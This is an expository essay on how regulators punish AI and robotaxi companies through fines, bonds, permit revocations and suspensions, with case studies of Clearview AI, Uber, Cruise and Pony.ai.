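Coffee proposed an "equity fine", in which the company would issue new shares to a fund for crime victims. It would keep its cash for wages and repairs, while existing shareholders would own a smaller part of the business. An equity fine can exceed what the company could pay in cash, because the value of shares reflects future profits. It doesn't help much if the company's shares are worth little.

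Some companies are deliberately set up to hold few assets. For example, a parent company can run its robotaxis through a subsidiary that leases its cars, licenses its software and keeps little cash. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analyzed this kind of situation in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full for the harm it causes.

Suppose a $2 million repair would remove a 10 percent chance of an accident costing $100 million. The repair is worthwhile because it avoids $10 million of expected harm, and a company with $100 million in assets would make it. A subsidiary with $15 million in assets can lose only that amount, so the repair would save it an expected $1.5 million, which is less than the repair costs.

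Shavell wrote about compensation for accidents, but the reasoning also applies to fines. Once a fine would take everything the subsidiary owns, raising it by $50 million makes no difference. Shavell also showed that such a company has less reason to buy liability insurance, because part of the premium would cover losses it could otherwise leave to its victims.

### Fines as prices

A company that can easily pay a fine may decide that the breach is worth the money. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) reports the best-known experiment on this. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini observed ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. Some parents came after closing time, so a teacher had to wait with their children. After four weeks, six centers introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $3, for each child whose parents came more than ten minutes late. The other four introduced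 no fine.

The fine increased lateness. Over the next few weeks, the number of late parents roughly doubled at the six centers, with no such increase at the four comparison centers. The six centers dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week, but the parents kept coming late.

Becker's condition can explain why a fine of 10 shekels failed to stop the lateness, since a babysitter would have cost more, but not why lateness rose when its cost went up. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have regarded the teacher's extra time as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, until the fine turned it into a service they could buy. Or they may not have known what the center would do about persistent lateness, and the fine showed them that the worst penalty was 10 shekels.

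The explanation about uncertainty should worry a regulator of driverless cars. A company that doesn't know how the regulator will respond when one of its cars blocks a fire engine may fear a suspension. If the response turns out to be a modest fine, the company can budget for it. Still, corporate executives differ greatly from parents who arrive late, and the experiment gives no reason to think that an $80 million penalty would encourage breaches.

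Treating a fine as a price is sometimes reasonable. Carrigan and Harrington (2015), in *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement*, distinguish absolute deterrence, which aims to prevent every violation, from optimal deterrence, which aims to prevent only inefficient ones. For optimal deterrence, the fine should equal the harm divided by the chance that the company will have to pay it, so that the company breaks the rule only when it gains more than others lose. That might be sensible for a robotaxi that double-parks, but it is a poor way to deal with a defect that could kill someone, because the regulator wants the defect repaired however much the company would pay to keep it.

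### Clearview AI

The size of a fine doesn't matter if the regulator cannot collect it. Clearview AI is an American company that copies photographs of faces from websites and social networks without permission and sells searches of them, mainly to police. European regulators have been trying to punish it since 2021.

In 2021, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, ordered Clearview to stop. The company did not reply, and it skipped its sanction hearing the next year. In October 2022, the CNIL fined it €20 million and gave it two months to comply, with a further penalty of €100,000 for each day after that. Clearview sent no proof of compliance, and the CNIL demanded another €5.2 million, according to IAPP's *CNIL orders additional 5.2M euro fine against Clearview AI*. The extra sum, equal to 52 days of penalties, dates from April 2023, according to *Facial recognition* (2023), a notice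 from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's regulators.

Italy and Greece each fined Clearview AI €20 million in 2022. In May 2023, Austria's authority ordered the company to erase a complainant's data and appoint an EU representative but did not fine it, according to the EDPB's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023). The Netherlands imposed the largest fine, €30.5 million, in September 2024 and also banned the use of Clearview in the country, Fortune (2024) reported.

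These fines total €95.7 million. Clearview had paid none of it by April 2025, according to *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon with Italy's IrpiMedia.

Clearview maintains that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to it, because it has no premises or customers there. The regulators reject this, but their main difficulty is collecting the fines. The company appears to have no assets in the EU to seize, and no treaty requires American courts to enforce a European administrative fine. A 2021 study for the European Data Protection Board had warned of this problem. Many countries, including the US, treat such fines as matters of public law and do not enforce them for other countries without a treaty.

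Greece's foreign ministry tried to deliver the decision fining Clearview AI through the consulate in New York, where the company lists its address, but "no representative showed up to receive it", according to an internal consular note from September 2024. Italy tried the same route and got no reply. In 2025 an Italian commissioner was working with the FTC to notify the company officially, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*. A Greek official told Solomon that the authority had chosen the maximum fine to name and shame the company and did not expect to receive the money.

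In Becker's terms, the regulators had detected the breach and set *F* in the tens of millions, but *p* was close to zero. Clearview kept growing. Privacy International, one of the groups that complained about the company, cites its early claim to hold more than 3 billion facial images in *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*. By October 2025 Clearview was claiming more than 60 billion photos, according to the Austrian privacy group noyb.

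Regulators and campaigners have since looked for people they can reach. The Dutch authority warned organizations in the Netherlands that they risked large fines if they used Clearview, and began investigating whether the company's directors could be personally liable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. The complaint relies on a section of Austria's Data Protection Act that makes certain GDPR breaches a crime, as PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* explains. The managers could in principle go to jail, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025), though probably only if they travel to Europe.

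In Britain, Clearview has fought in court instead of staying away. In May 2022, the ICO fined it more than £7.5 million and served it with an enforcement notice. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the ICO had no jurisdiction, but in October 2025 a higher tribunal allowed the ICO's appeal in part. Clearview went to the Court of Appeal, which heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. No ruling had appeared by early December.

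Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, explains that UK law covers a foreign company if its use of personal data relates to monitoring the behavior of people in the UK. The court must decide whether Clearview does such monitoring itself. If it does not, the court must decide whether its work relates to its customers' monitoring, and whether serving foreign governments puts that work beyond the law's scope. Rijo notes that Clearview's written argument was not among the published documents, so he relies on the account given by Privacy International, which supports the regulator.

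Clearview AI may care more about its data than about the £7.5 million fine. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that the company has argued an order to delete data could end its business. Its former chief executive said it was impossible to delete French residents' data because nobody can tell from a photograph whether someone is French. If the same is true of British residents, complying with a deletion order could mean deleting far more than their data.

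American plaintiffs can at least bring Clearview to court, but getting money out of it is harder. The company agreed to settle a class action over biometric privacy by giving the plaintiffs a stake worth 23 percent of the company instead of cash, which is close to Coffee's equity fine. A federal appeals court threw out the deal in July 2026. *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say* (Bilyk, 2026) reports that the judges thought the lawyers had designed it largely to preserve their own chance of a large payout. According to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*, the judges also held that someone representing the nationwide class should have agreed before the lower court approved such "meager" benefits.

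European fines are more effective against companies with a European presence. Experts interviewed by Solomon named Google, Amazon and Meta as companies the EU has held to account. The law firm CMS's *Enforcement Tracker Report 2026* (2026) counts about €6.11 billion in GDPR fines imposed since 2018, including €1.2 billion against Meta, although the total doesn't show how much governments have collected.

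A robotaxi company is more like Meta than Clearview, because it needs cars and depots in the places it serves. A company that sells a software agent over the internet may need nothing there.

### Evidence that fines can work

Where regulators can collect, a fine may influence many companies besides the one that pays it. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005). In the year after a regulator fined a mill, the violation rate across the whole state fell by about two thirds. Almost all of that drop came from the fine's effect on the regulator's reputation, which also influenced mills that had not been fined. Nonmonetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

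Mills report their own discharges, so a mill that exceeds its limits can expect the regulator to know. The mill is less sure that the regulator will act, and a fine on another mill in the state is good evidence that it will. Most of the benefit of a fine comes from its effect on mills other than the one that paid. The result is less encouraging for the bottom of the enforcement pyramid, where regulators rely on measures that cost the violator nothing.

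Other companies can learn from a fine only if they hear about it. For *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (2005), Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan chose eight serious cases that the EPA had publicized in 2000, then telephoned the people responsible for environmental compliance at 233 facilities in the same industries and states. In one of the cases, a Kentucky chemical plant stored fuming sulfuric acid in a tank with iron pipes. The pipes corroded, a thousand residents had to leave their homes, and the company paid an $850,000 penalty.

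Only 42 percent of respondents recognized the case from their own industry, though 89 percent recalled at least one fine against another company. The median respondent could recall only eight fines nationwide in the past year or two, while Louisiana alone had fined 31 companies in a single year. Of the respondents who guessed the size of the fine in their industry's case, 68 percent guessed about a tenth of the actual amount.

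Such errors can keep a fine from deterring violations. If the fleet operator believes that an $80 million fine would be $8 million, it calculates an expected penalty of $2 million and leaves the defect unfixed. Respondents were more pessimistic about getting caught, with a median estimate of a 70 percent chance for a serious violation, so the two errors may partly offset each other.

Even so, 63 percent reported that they had at some time acted on news of a penalty elsewhere. The most common response was to review their compliance programs, but about a third of all respondents had installed new equipment. Fear of punishment does not seem to explain this, because respondents who thought detection and a fine more likely were no more likely to have acted. Thornton and colleagues suggest that most of the companies already meant to comply, and that news of a fine reminded them to check their own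 operations and reassured them that competitors were not getting away with cheating. That fits Bowles's view that most firms comply so long as the government punishes the few that never will.

The survey has obvious weaknesses. Managers were describing their own good behavior, and they were asked about anything they had ever done, while the measure of fear covered only what they thought at the time of the call. Thornton and colleagues also caution that American environmental law had been in force for a quarter of a century, and that publicized penalties may matter more when a regulatory program is new. Regulation of driverless cars and AI agents is at that earlier stage.

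The two studies can be reconciled because they cover different kinds of facilities. Paper mills are large plants that report regularly to the same authorities, while about 70 percent of the facilities in the survey had fewer than 100 employees. Robotaxi companies are much more like the mills, and each would hear about a rival's fine within hours. Most of the thousands of businesses that use AI agents would probably never hear about a fine against another.

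### Making fines harder to escape

A penalty that grows each day works well against a company that delays. Before the regulator detects the defect, the fleet operator's fine has to be four times its gain because the operator will probably never pay it. Once the regulator has found the defect and ordered a repair, the operator is almost certain to pay for further delay. It gains about $55,000 a day by waiting, so a daily penalty slightly above that makes delay unprofitable. France's penalty of €100,000 a day would have been enough if France could have collected it from such a company. Clearview did not pay, so the daily penalty only increased the amount it owed.

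Caps based on turnover allow larger fines against large companies, for which a fixed maximum is trivial. For such a cap to work against a thinly capitalized subsidiary, the law has to count the revenue of the whole corporate group, as the GDPR can. That raises the maximum fine but does not necessarily make the parent pay it.

Regulators can also require companies to guarantee payment in advance. With a surety bond, a company pays a bank or insurer to guarantee a fixed sum. If the company fails to meet its obligation, the guarantor pays and then tries to recover the money from the company. Before testing driverless cars on California's roads, a company must show that it could pay $5 million, through insurance, a surety bond or proof of self-insurance.

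That requirement protects people injured by the cars and does not guarantee payment of a regulator's fine. The amount is also only one sixteenth of the $80 million in the example. A state could demand a larger bond, payable to the regulator after a proven breach, but guarantors charge financially weak companies more or turn them away. A larger bond would therefore keep judgment-proof operators off the road, along with some careful start-ups that have little money.

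Compulsory insurance can improve safety as well as pay victims if, as Shavell noted, the insurer can see how careful the company is. The insurer can then charge more for a dangerous fleet, which gives the company a reason to make the $2 million repair. If the insurer can't tell, insurance may make the company less careful, because the insurer bears the loss. Driverless cars record enough data for an insurer to judge them fairly well. Insurance is less useful for fines themselves, because many legal systems restrict insurance against fines and a company insured against a fine would have less reason to fear it.

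A guarantee from the parent company is the most direct remedy when a subsidiary has too little money to pay a fine. Suppose the fleet operator has $30 million in assets and a one-in-four chance of a $100 million fine. It can lose at most $30 million, so its expected penalty is $7.5 million and the breach is profitable. If its parent has guaranteed the fine and can afford it, the group's expected penalty is $25 million and the breach is no longer profitable.

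The parent has no reason to sign once a fine is likely, so the regulator has to ask for its signature while the company still wants something from the regulator. For a robotaxi company, the obvious time is when it applies for a permit, but most developers of software agents never apply for one.

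## Revoking and suspending permission to operate: Uber and Cruise

A regulator can withdraw a company's permission to operate without having to collect any money. California's DMV has done this to Uber and Cruise, and people often misdescribe both cases. In 2016 the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars, because Uber had never applied for a permit that the DMV could revoke. In 2023 it suspended two of Cruise's permits and revoked none.

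Because of this difference, Uber could regain permission by filling in an application, while Cruise had to convince the DMV that it had corrected its faults. The DMV set no end date for Cruise's suspension.

### Uber in San Francisco

On 14 December 2016, Uber launched a self-driving service in San Francisco, using Volvos with an employee in the driver's seat. California required a permit to test such cars. The permit cost $150, according to ITS International, and 20 other companies had one. The DMV wrote to Uber the same day, ordering it to "cease the operations" until it had a permit (Reuters, *California Tells Uber to Halt Its Fleet of Self-Driving Cars*, 2016).

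Anthony Levandowski, who ran Uber's self-driving program, replied that the rule did not apply to Uber's cars. California law defined an autonomous vehicle as one that could drive without a person actively controlling or monitoring it, and according to Fortune (2016), he argued that Uber's cars could not.

Uber's argument had some basis, because carmakers were already selling systems that steered and braked under a driver's supervision, and their customers needed no testing permit. But California had no rules for testing without a driver until 2018, so in 2016 every company with a permit had someone supervising its cars. If supervision had been enough to take a car outside the definition of an autonomous vehicle, the permit requirement would have covered almost nothing.

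The permit cost only $150, so its price cannot explain Uber's refusal to get one. Permit holders had to report crashes and every time a driver took over from the software, and those reports became public. Uber complained that such rules made innovation needlessly difficult, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber vs. California*. Levandowski denied that the company was trying to avoid reporting crashes. Still, a public record of software failures could cost a company racing its rivals far more than the permit fee.

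Two days after the launch, the DMV brought in the state's lawyers. In *'Department of Motor Vehicles' Communication to Uber*, Neri and Tigno (2016) wrote for California's attorney general that the state would seek an injunction unless Uber removed the cars immediately. Uber kept driving them, and to get the injunction the state would have had to persuade a judge that Uber had misread the definition.

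On 21 December the DMV revoked the cars' registrations, which it could do without a judge, on the ground that Uber had not properly marked them as test vehicles. Uber announced that it had stopped using the cars and gave the revocation as its reason, though KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, could not establish which happened first. The DMV's ground still assumed that these were autonomous test cars, which Uber disputed. But Uber, rather than the DMV, would now have to go to court, and its cars would be parked in the meantime.

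In one week the DMV moved from a letter to a legal threat to a sanction, much as the enforcement pyramid recommends. It also eased off quickly, and on the day of the revocation its director, Jean Shiomoto, offered to help personally with a permit application, which could take as little as three days.

Uber's week of defiance had also made the sanction politically easier to impose. A video showed one of the cars running a red light, and cyclists complained that the cars could not make a legal right turn across a bike lane. Mayor Ed Lee, who supported the technology, backed the DMV.

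Uber gave in, and in March 2017 it received a permit to test two Volvos with 48 approved drivers, according to KQED's *Now, Was That So Hard?* The revocation had stopped the unpermitted cars in California and brought the company into the state's permit system in less than three months.

### The move to Arizona

Uber could resume testing without waiting for a permit because other states didn't require one. KPBS (2016) reported that by 23 December Uber had shipped its cars to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey welcomed them with "open arms and wide open roads". The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) presented the absence of any special permit or license as part of the state's appeal.

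On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, near Phoenix. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It repeatedly changed its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other, and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it never determined that she was crossing the car's path. Uber had programmed the car to delay braking for a second after detecting an emergency, and had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking. The remaining safeguard was the operator in the driver's seat, whose phone was streaming a television show.

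The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing among the contributing factors. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew in each car from two people to one. The company filmed its operators but seldom checked the recordings.

California is at most partly to blame for the crash. The DMV had taken 16 cars off its roads, while by 2018 Uber kept about half of its 200 self-driving cars in Arizona, according to *Arizona governor suspends Uber's ability to test self-driving cars* (Schwartz, 2018). Arizona had been courting developers since 2015, so Uber might well have built a fleet there anyway.

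A California permit might not have saved Herzberg either. California required some earlier testing under controlled conditions and trained operators who actively monitored the car, but it did not require a second person. The NTSB notes that nobody has comprehensively studied whether rules like these make testing safer. It also reports criticism of California's requirement to count takeovers, because a company can lower its count by letting the software keep control in riskier situations.

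The revocation pushed some testing from California, which collected reports, to Arizona, which collected almost none. Arizona required a written safety statement only from developers testing with nobody in the car, so Uber never had to submit one. A state can withdraw permission only for its own roads, so the sanction is much weaker if a neighboring state allows the testing.

### Arizona's suspension and Uber's return

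On 26 March 2018, eight days after the crash, Ducey suspended Uber's testing in Arizona. In a letter to Uber's chief executive, he called the crash "an unquestionable failure" to put public safety first (Korosec, 2018, *Uber's Self-Driving Vehicle Tests Have Been Suspended by Arizona's Governor*). Uber had already halted testing in every city, so the suspension took no cars off the road, but it meant Uber could no longer decide by itself when to resume in Arizona.

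Arizona's suspension of Uber gave other companies reason to expect trouble if one of their vehicles killed someone, but it set no new standard for them to meet. More than a year later, according to the NTSB, any of them could still test exactly as Uber had on the night of the crash.

Uber closed its Tempe operation in May 2018 and resumed testing that December in Pittsburgh. Its cars kept to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles an hour, with two people in each. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and Uber's software no longer held back the brakes. When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with the newer software, the car braked more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided Herzberg.

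These were real improvements, but Uber made them after internal and outside reviews and meetings with NTSB investigators. They are hard to credit to a suspension in a state that Uber had left.

Pennsylvania had meanwhile introduced a voluntary testing permit, with guidance that drew heavily on the Tempe crash, and Uber applied for it. State officials told the NTSB that companies wanted the permit as a stamp of approval. Uber had refused to get a compulsory permit two years earlier, so its application suggests that after Tempe its need for a regulator's endorsement outweighed its fear of the paperwork.

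Uber had let its California permit lapse after the crash. The DMV reinstated it in February 2020, and Uber returned to San Francisco with two cars, which ran only in daylight and with safety drivers, according to *Uber resumes AV testing in San Francisco* (Carey, 2020). Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, a rival developer, that December.

### The Cruise crash and what officials saw

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman in a crosswalk and fled. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

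Cruise later explained that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of staying where it was. Dan Luu, a software engineer who published notes on the company's investigation, adds that the car could have driven as far as 100 feet. It stopped sooner only because its wheels were turning at different speeds, which the software misread as a sensor failure.

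Cruise met the DMV and the California Highway Patrol the next day. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the video the department saw ended when the car first stopped and that Cruise did not mention any further movement. The DMV learned of the further movement from another agency, asked for the rest of the footage, and received it on 13 October.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, gave a different account after interviewing 88 employees and contractors and reviewing more than 200,000 documents. It concluded that Cruise had played, or tried to play, a 45-second video of the whole event at its meetings with officials. In three meetings, a bad internet connection probably kept the officials from seeing all of it. Cruise's staff had planned to let the video "speak for itself", so they never mentioned the dragging, although more than 100 employees knew about it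 by then. The firm found no proof that anyone had meant to deceive the regulators.

The lawyers worked for Cruise, so they were not neutral, and Luu notes that they interviewed no officials. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) points out that the law firm was still reviewing documents when it issued its report. Some employees had also been unavailable, partly because Cruise had laid off staff.

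The story about the connection is still plausible. That afternoon, Cruise showed the video without trouble to San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials, who noticed the dragging and asked about it.

But a bad connection cannot explain what happened at the CPUC, which heard about the crash by telephone. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), a Cruise employee told an analyst there that the car had stopped immediately on impact, and did not mention what it did next. Cruise employees maintain that the commission had declined an offer of the full video.

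### Two grounds for suspension

On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit on two grounds. The first was that the vehicles were not safe for the public, because a car that drives off with a person underneath it may be unable to respond properly to such accidents. The second was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by omission. The DMV reasoned that this had made it harder for the department to judge the cars' safety in time, which put the public at risk.

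Because the DMV based its second ground on the omission, it did not have to settle the argument about the video. It was enough that Cruise knew about the dragging and failed to mention it. The CPUC's rule against misleading the commission likewise does not require intent. A regulator that had to prove deliberate deception would have needed months to conduct interviews and review emails before it could act.

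The DMV also suspended Cruise's permit to test cars with nobody inside, although the car in the crash had been operating under the deployment permit. California DMV (2023) explained that the driverless test cars might lack the same ability. This inference was sensible because a fault in shared software can affect a whole fleet. Cruise kept its third permit, for testing with a safety driver.

Both suspensions took effect immediately, and requesting a hearing would not have paused them. Police could also impound any car Cruise operated under a suspended permit.

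The suspension took effect immediately, but the DMV issued it 22 days after the crash and 11 days after receiving the full video. According to Luu's notes, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked on 3 October whether to ground the fleet, and two senior executives decided against it. The cars kept carrying passengers for three weeks with the fault uncorrected. If Cruise had described the dragging at the first meeting, the DMV could have considered a suspension that day. This is a good reason to treat the omission as a safety problem in itself.

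The DMV had already used an intermediate sanction. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, it asked the company to halve its San Francisco fleet, and Cruise agreed. The robotaxi game suggests that a middle step makes sudden suspensions less likely, but the DMV still imposed one because the later crash revealed a new danger and Cruise's omission had damaged the department's trust in the company.

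### The end of Cruise

Cruise learned on the morning of 24 October that the DMV had suspended its permit, and it stopped its driverless cars in San Francisco. KQED reported that the CPUC then suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers, which depended on the DMV permit.

The DMV had no power over Cruise's cars in Arizona and Texas, but Cruise stopped those too. It halted driverless service nationwide, then all driving, including in cars with a person at the wheel. Uber, by contrast, had responded to losing its registrations by sending its cars to Arizona.

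The difference probably arose because a Cruise car had badly injured someone, federal investigators were looking into it, and General Motors, Cruise's majority owner, had a reputation and a much larger car business to protect. A state suspension is more likely to have national effects when the company has more to lose than its permit in that state.

Cruise updated the software and recalled 950 driving systems in November. Its chief executive and chief product officer left, and nine others left in December, including leaders of the legal, government affairs and safety teams. Carscoops reported that Cruise cut 24 percent of its workforce.

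None of this restored the suspended permits. The DMV's orders required Cruise to show that it had taken "appropriate action to correct the deficiencies", and the form for requesting reinstatement required little more than a signature. The California DMV announced in its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) that it had given Cruise the steps needed to apply for reinstatement, that it would have to be satisfied before reinstating the permits, and that suspensions had no set length.

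A flexible standard was useful because the DMV could not know in October what else might be wrong at Cruise. But it also left the company and potential investors unable to tell how much longer the suspension might last. Cruise had repaired the software within weeks, so the rest of the wait was about whether the DMV could trust the company, which is much harder to test than a software update.

In 2024, Cruise resumed testing with safety drivers in a few cities. On 10 December, General Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition. Cruise's driverless permits were still suspended at the time.

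### Cruise's fines and losses

Cruise also paid three penalties for omitting information, the first to the CPUC. At a hearing, an administrative law judge asked why Cruise should pay the $75,000 it had proposed when the maximum was $112,500. Cruise's president immediately raised the offer to the maximum, according to Local News Matters.

Claims Journal (2024) reported that the maximum fine was $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise withheld information. The commission's earlier ruling had also cited a general power to fine utilities up to $100,000 per offense. That would have come to $1.5 million over 15 days, but the power applies only where the law provides no other penalty. SFist (2024) reported that the commission rejected calls for an independent investigation. According to NBC Bay Area, the commission left Cruise's passenger permit suspended and gave no date for reinstating it.

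Cruise paid $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA over incomplete crash reports and $500,000 to resolve a federal criminal charge. The table compares these amounts with the $435 million loss General Motors reported for Cruise in one quarter of 2024. The last column shows how long Cruise took to lose each amount at that rate.

| Payment | Amount | Equivalent time at Cruise's rate of loss |
|---|---|---|
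| CPUC penalty | $112,500 | 34 minutes |
| Federal criminal case | $500,000 | 2.5 hours |
| NHTSA settlement | $1.5 million | 7.5 hours |
| All three penalties | $2.1 million | Under 11 hours |
| Reported settlement with the injured woman | $8 million | 40 hours |

The penalties were tiny for a company spending money at this rate. Most of Cruise's loss of $435 million a quarter had causes other than the suspension. Cruise was an unprofitable research company long before the crash, and General Motors reported a loss of more than $700 million at Cruise for July to September 2023, the last full quarter before the suspension. The quarterly loss fell afterwards, as Cruise dismissed staff and parked its cars.

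Lost fares can explain very little of the loss. Even if all 950 of the recalled driving systems had been in cars carrying passengers, and each car would have earned $200 a day, the fares would have come to about $17 million a quarter, or 4 percent of the loss. Nearly all the rest was the cost of engineers, equipment and other things Cruise needed with or without a permit, plus an unknown amount for lawyers and safety reviews that it might otherwise have avoided.

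The suspension's greater harm to Cruise was probably the delay, which a quarterly loss does not measure. For more than a year, Cruise kept funding an expensive business but could not put driverless cars on California's roads, while Waymo carried passengers in San Francisco. That must have made it harder for General Motors to justify spending more on Cruise.

The suspension contributed to Cruise's end, but it is impossible to say how much, and the evidence does not show that it was the main cause. The crash would have hurt Cruise's reputation even without a suspension, the company itself decided to halt operations nationwide, and General Motors might have found the robotaxi business too expensive anyway.

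### Pony.ai

Pony.ai, a robotaxi developer with operations in China and California, lost two California permits without injuring anyone. In October 2021, one of its driverless test cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign in Fremont, and the DMV suspended its driverless testing permit about three weeks later. In May 2022, the DMV revoked its permit for testing with safety drivers because the company had failed to monitor those drivers' driving records.

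| Case | What the state withdrew | Reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, California, 2016 | 16 vehicle registrations (revoked) | Cars not marked as test vehicles | Cars moved to Arizona; California permit within three months |
| Uber, Arizona, 2018 | Permission to test (suspended) | Fatal crash | Uber left Arizona; resumed in Pittsburgh |
| Pony.ai, 2021 | Driverless testing permit (suspended) | Crash without injuries | Testing continued with safety drivers |
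| Pony.ai, 2022 | Permit to test with safety drivers (revoked) | Drivers' records not monitored | Business continued in China |
| Cruise, 2023 | Deployment and driverless testing permits (suspended) | Unsafe vehicles; omission | National halt; closure 14 months later |

Pony.ai survived because its main business was in China, where it went on to run robotaxis in several cities. Its losses in California were much less damaging than Cruise's, even though the DMV took away all its testing permits there. The same sanction can therefore hurt one company much more than another, depending on where else they operate and how much their owners are willing to spend.

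The Pony.ai cases also made the DMV's later threats more credible. Before Cruise's crash, the DMV had already withdrawn permits over a collision with a traffic sign and over poor record-keeping, so companies had good reason to expect that it would not hesitate after a serious injury.

### What suspension achieves

Withdrawing permission is very effective at stopping a hazard within the regulator's jurisdiction. Uber's cars left San Francisco's streets within a week of their launch, and Cruise's left within hours of the DMV's decision. But a suspension can't control how soon the regulator learns the facts or whether another state will accept the cars, so the decision may come late and the company may then move its cars elsewhere.

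Stopping the cars does not always make people safer, because riders then travel in vehicles driven by humans. According to Luu's notes, the October crash was the first to injure a pedestrian in more than 5 million miles of Cruise's driving, and a human driver had caused the initial collision. If Cruise's cars were safer overall than the average driver, taking them off the road could have led to more injuries.

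This objection would be stronger against a permanent ban. The DMV was responding to a specific, severe fault that might be present in every car, rather than judging Cruise's average safety, and it had reason to doubt that the company would volunteer information about other faults. That justified a pause until someone had repaired the fault and checked for similar ones. By the following summer, the software had long since been repaired, and the case for keeping every driverless car off the road depended much more on what the DMV thought of the company.

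Regulators can bring a company into compliance more easily when the breach is simple. The dispute with Uber ended after the DMV offered the permit the company needed. Cruise needed better software, different managers and a new relationship with its regulators, and the DMV published no test for judging the management or the relationship. Without such a test, a regulator can hardly forgive a company as promptly as tit-for-tat requires.

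The effect on other companies is harder to judge. If the DMV had let Uber carry on in 2016, the 20 companies with permits would have had little reason to keep publishing their software's failures. In 2023 any robotaxi company could see what had happened to Cruise. But there are so few such companies, and so much else was changing in the industry, that no one can measure deterrence as Shimshack and Ward did for paper mills.

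Suspending Cruise also had relatively few drawbacks for the state. Riders in San Francisco could still use Waymo's robotaxis, and the city attorney and the Teamsters union had been demanding tougher action. A regulator would find it harder to suspend the only operator in a city whose residents relied on it. Companies may therefore take the threat of suspension less seriously as they grow.

### The incentive to hide a crash

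The most troubling objection to suspension is that the threat of a ruinous sanction may lead other companies to withhold information. Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that a robotaxi has a bad crash and officials do not yet understand the worst of it. If the company tells them everything, it has a 50 percent chance of a short suspension costing $40 million, an expected cost of $20 million. If it hides the worst part and officials find out, it gets a long suspension costing $400 million.

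Hiding then pays only if the chance of discovery is below 5 percent. But if an honest company were certain to get the same $400 million suspension, hiding would pay whenever there was any chance of getting away with it. Regulators therefore encourage concealment by treating honest companies almost as harshly as dishonest ones, rather than through severity alone.

Cruise's omission of the dragging was one of the grounds for its suspension, so the lesson for other companies should be to disclose more. Cruise also had no sensible reason to hide the dragging, because discovery was almost certain. Firefighters had freed the woman from under the car, a contractor had photographed the trail it left, city officials had watched the full video, and Forbes published a story about the dragging four days after the crash.

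Quinn Emanuel's account suggests that nobody made such a calculation. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first collision, and the lawyers described an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. If so, a harsher penalty for concealment might have made no difference on the morning of 3 October. But it could still give companies a reason to decide, before any crash, who will tell the regulator what happened.

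The reply is only partly convincing, because the DMV suspended Cruise for both reasons at once. Other companies can't tell what would have happened if Cruise had described the dragging at the first meeting. It might have been suspended for a few weeks while it repaired the software, or lost its permits for just as long as it did. Pony.ai's experience is not reassuring, since the DMV suspended its permit in 2021 over a much less serious crash without accusing it of hiding anything.

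The DMV could have made the incentive to disclose clearer by setting separate conditions for each ground for suspension. It could have ended the suspension for unsafe vehicles once Cruise had shown that its software repair worked, and added a fixed period for the omission. A company deciding how much to disclose after a crash would then know how much time withholding information would add to its suspension.

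## Partial restrictions and penalties put on hold: Waymo and Tesla

Cruise halved its San Francisco fleet in August 2023 at the California DMV's request. Since April 2026, the DMV has had explicit power to order such a cut. According to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), it can limit the size of a fleet, where the cars drive, how fast and in what weather when public safety requires it.

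Different limits suit different faults. If a company has too few remote assistants to rescue stuck cars, a smaller fleet lets them keep up. If its sensors struggle in fog, the cars can stay parked until the fog clears. Such limits hurt the company and its riders far less than a suspension, and the DMV's threats are more believable when it has an option between a letter and a shutdown. But the department has to know where or when the fault causes harm. It could hardly have contained Cruise's fault this way, because a car might have hit and dragged someone on any street at any hour.

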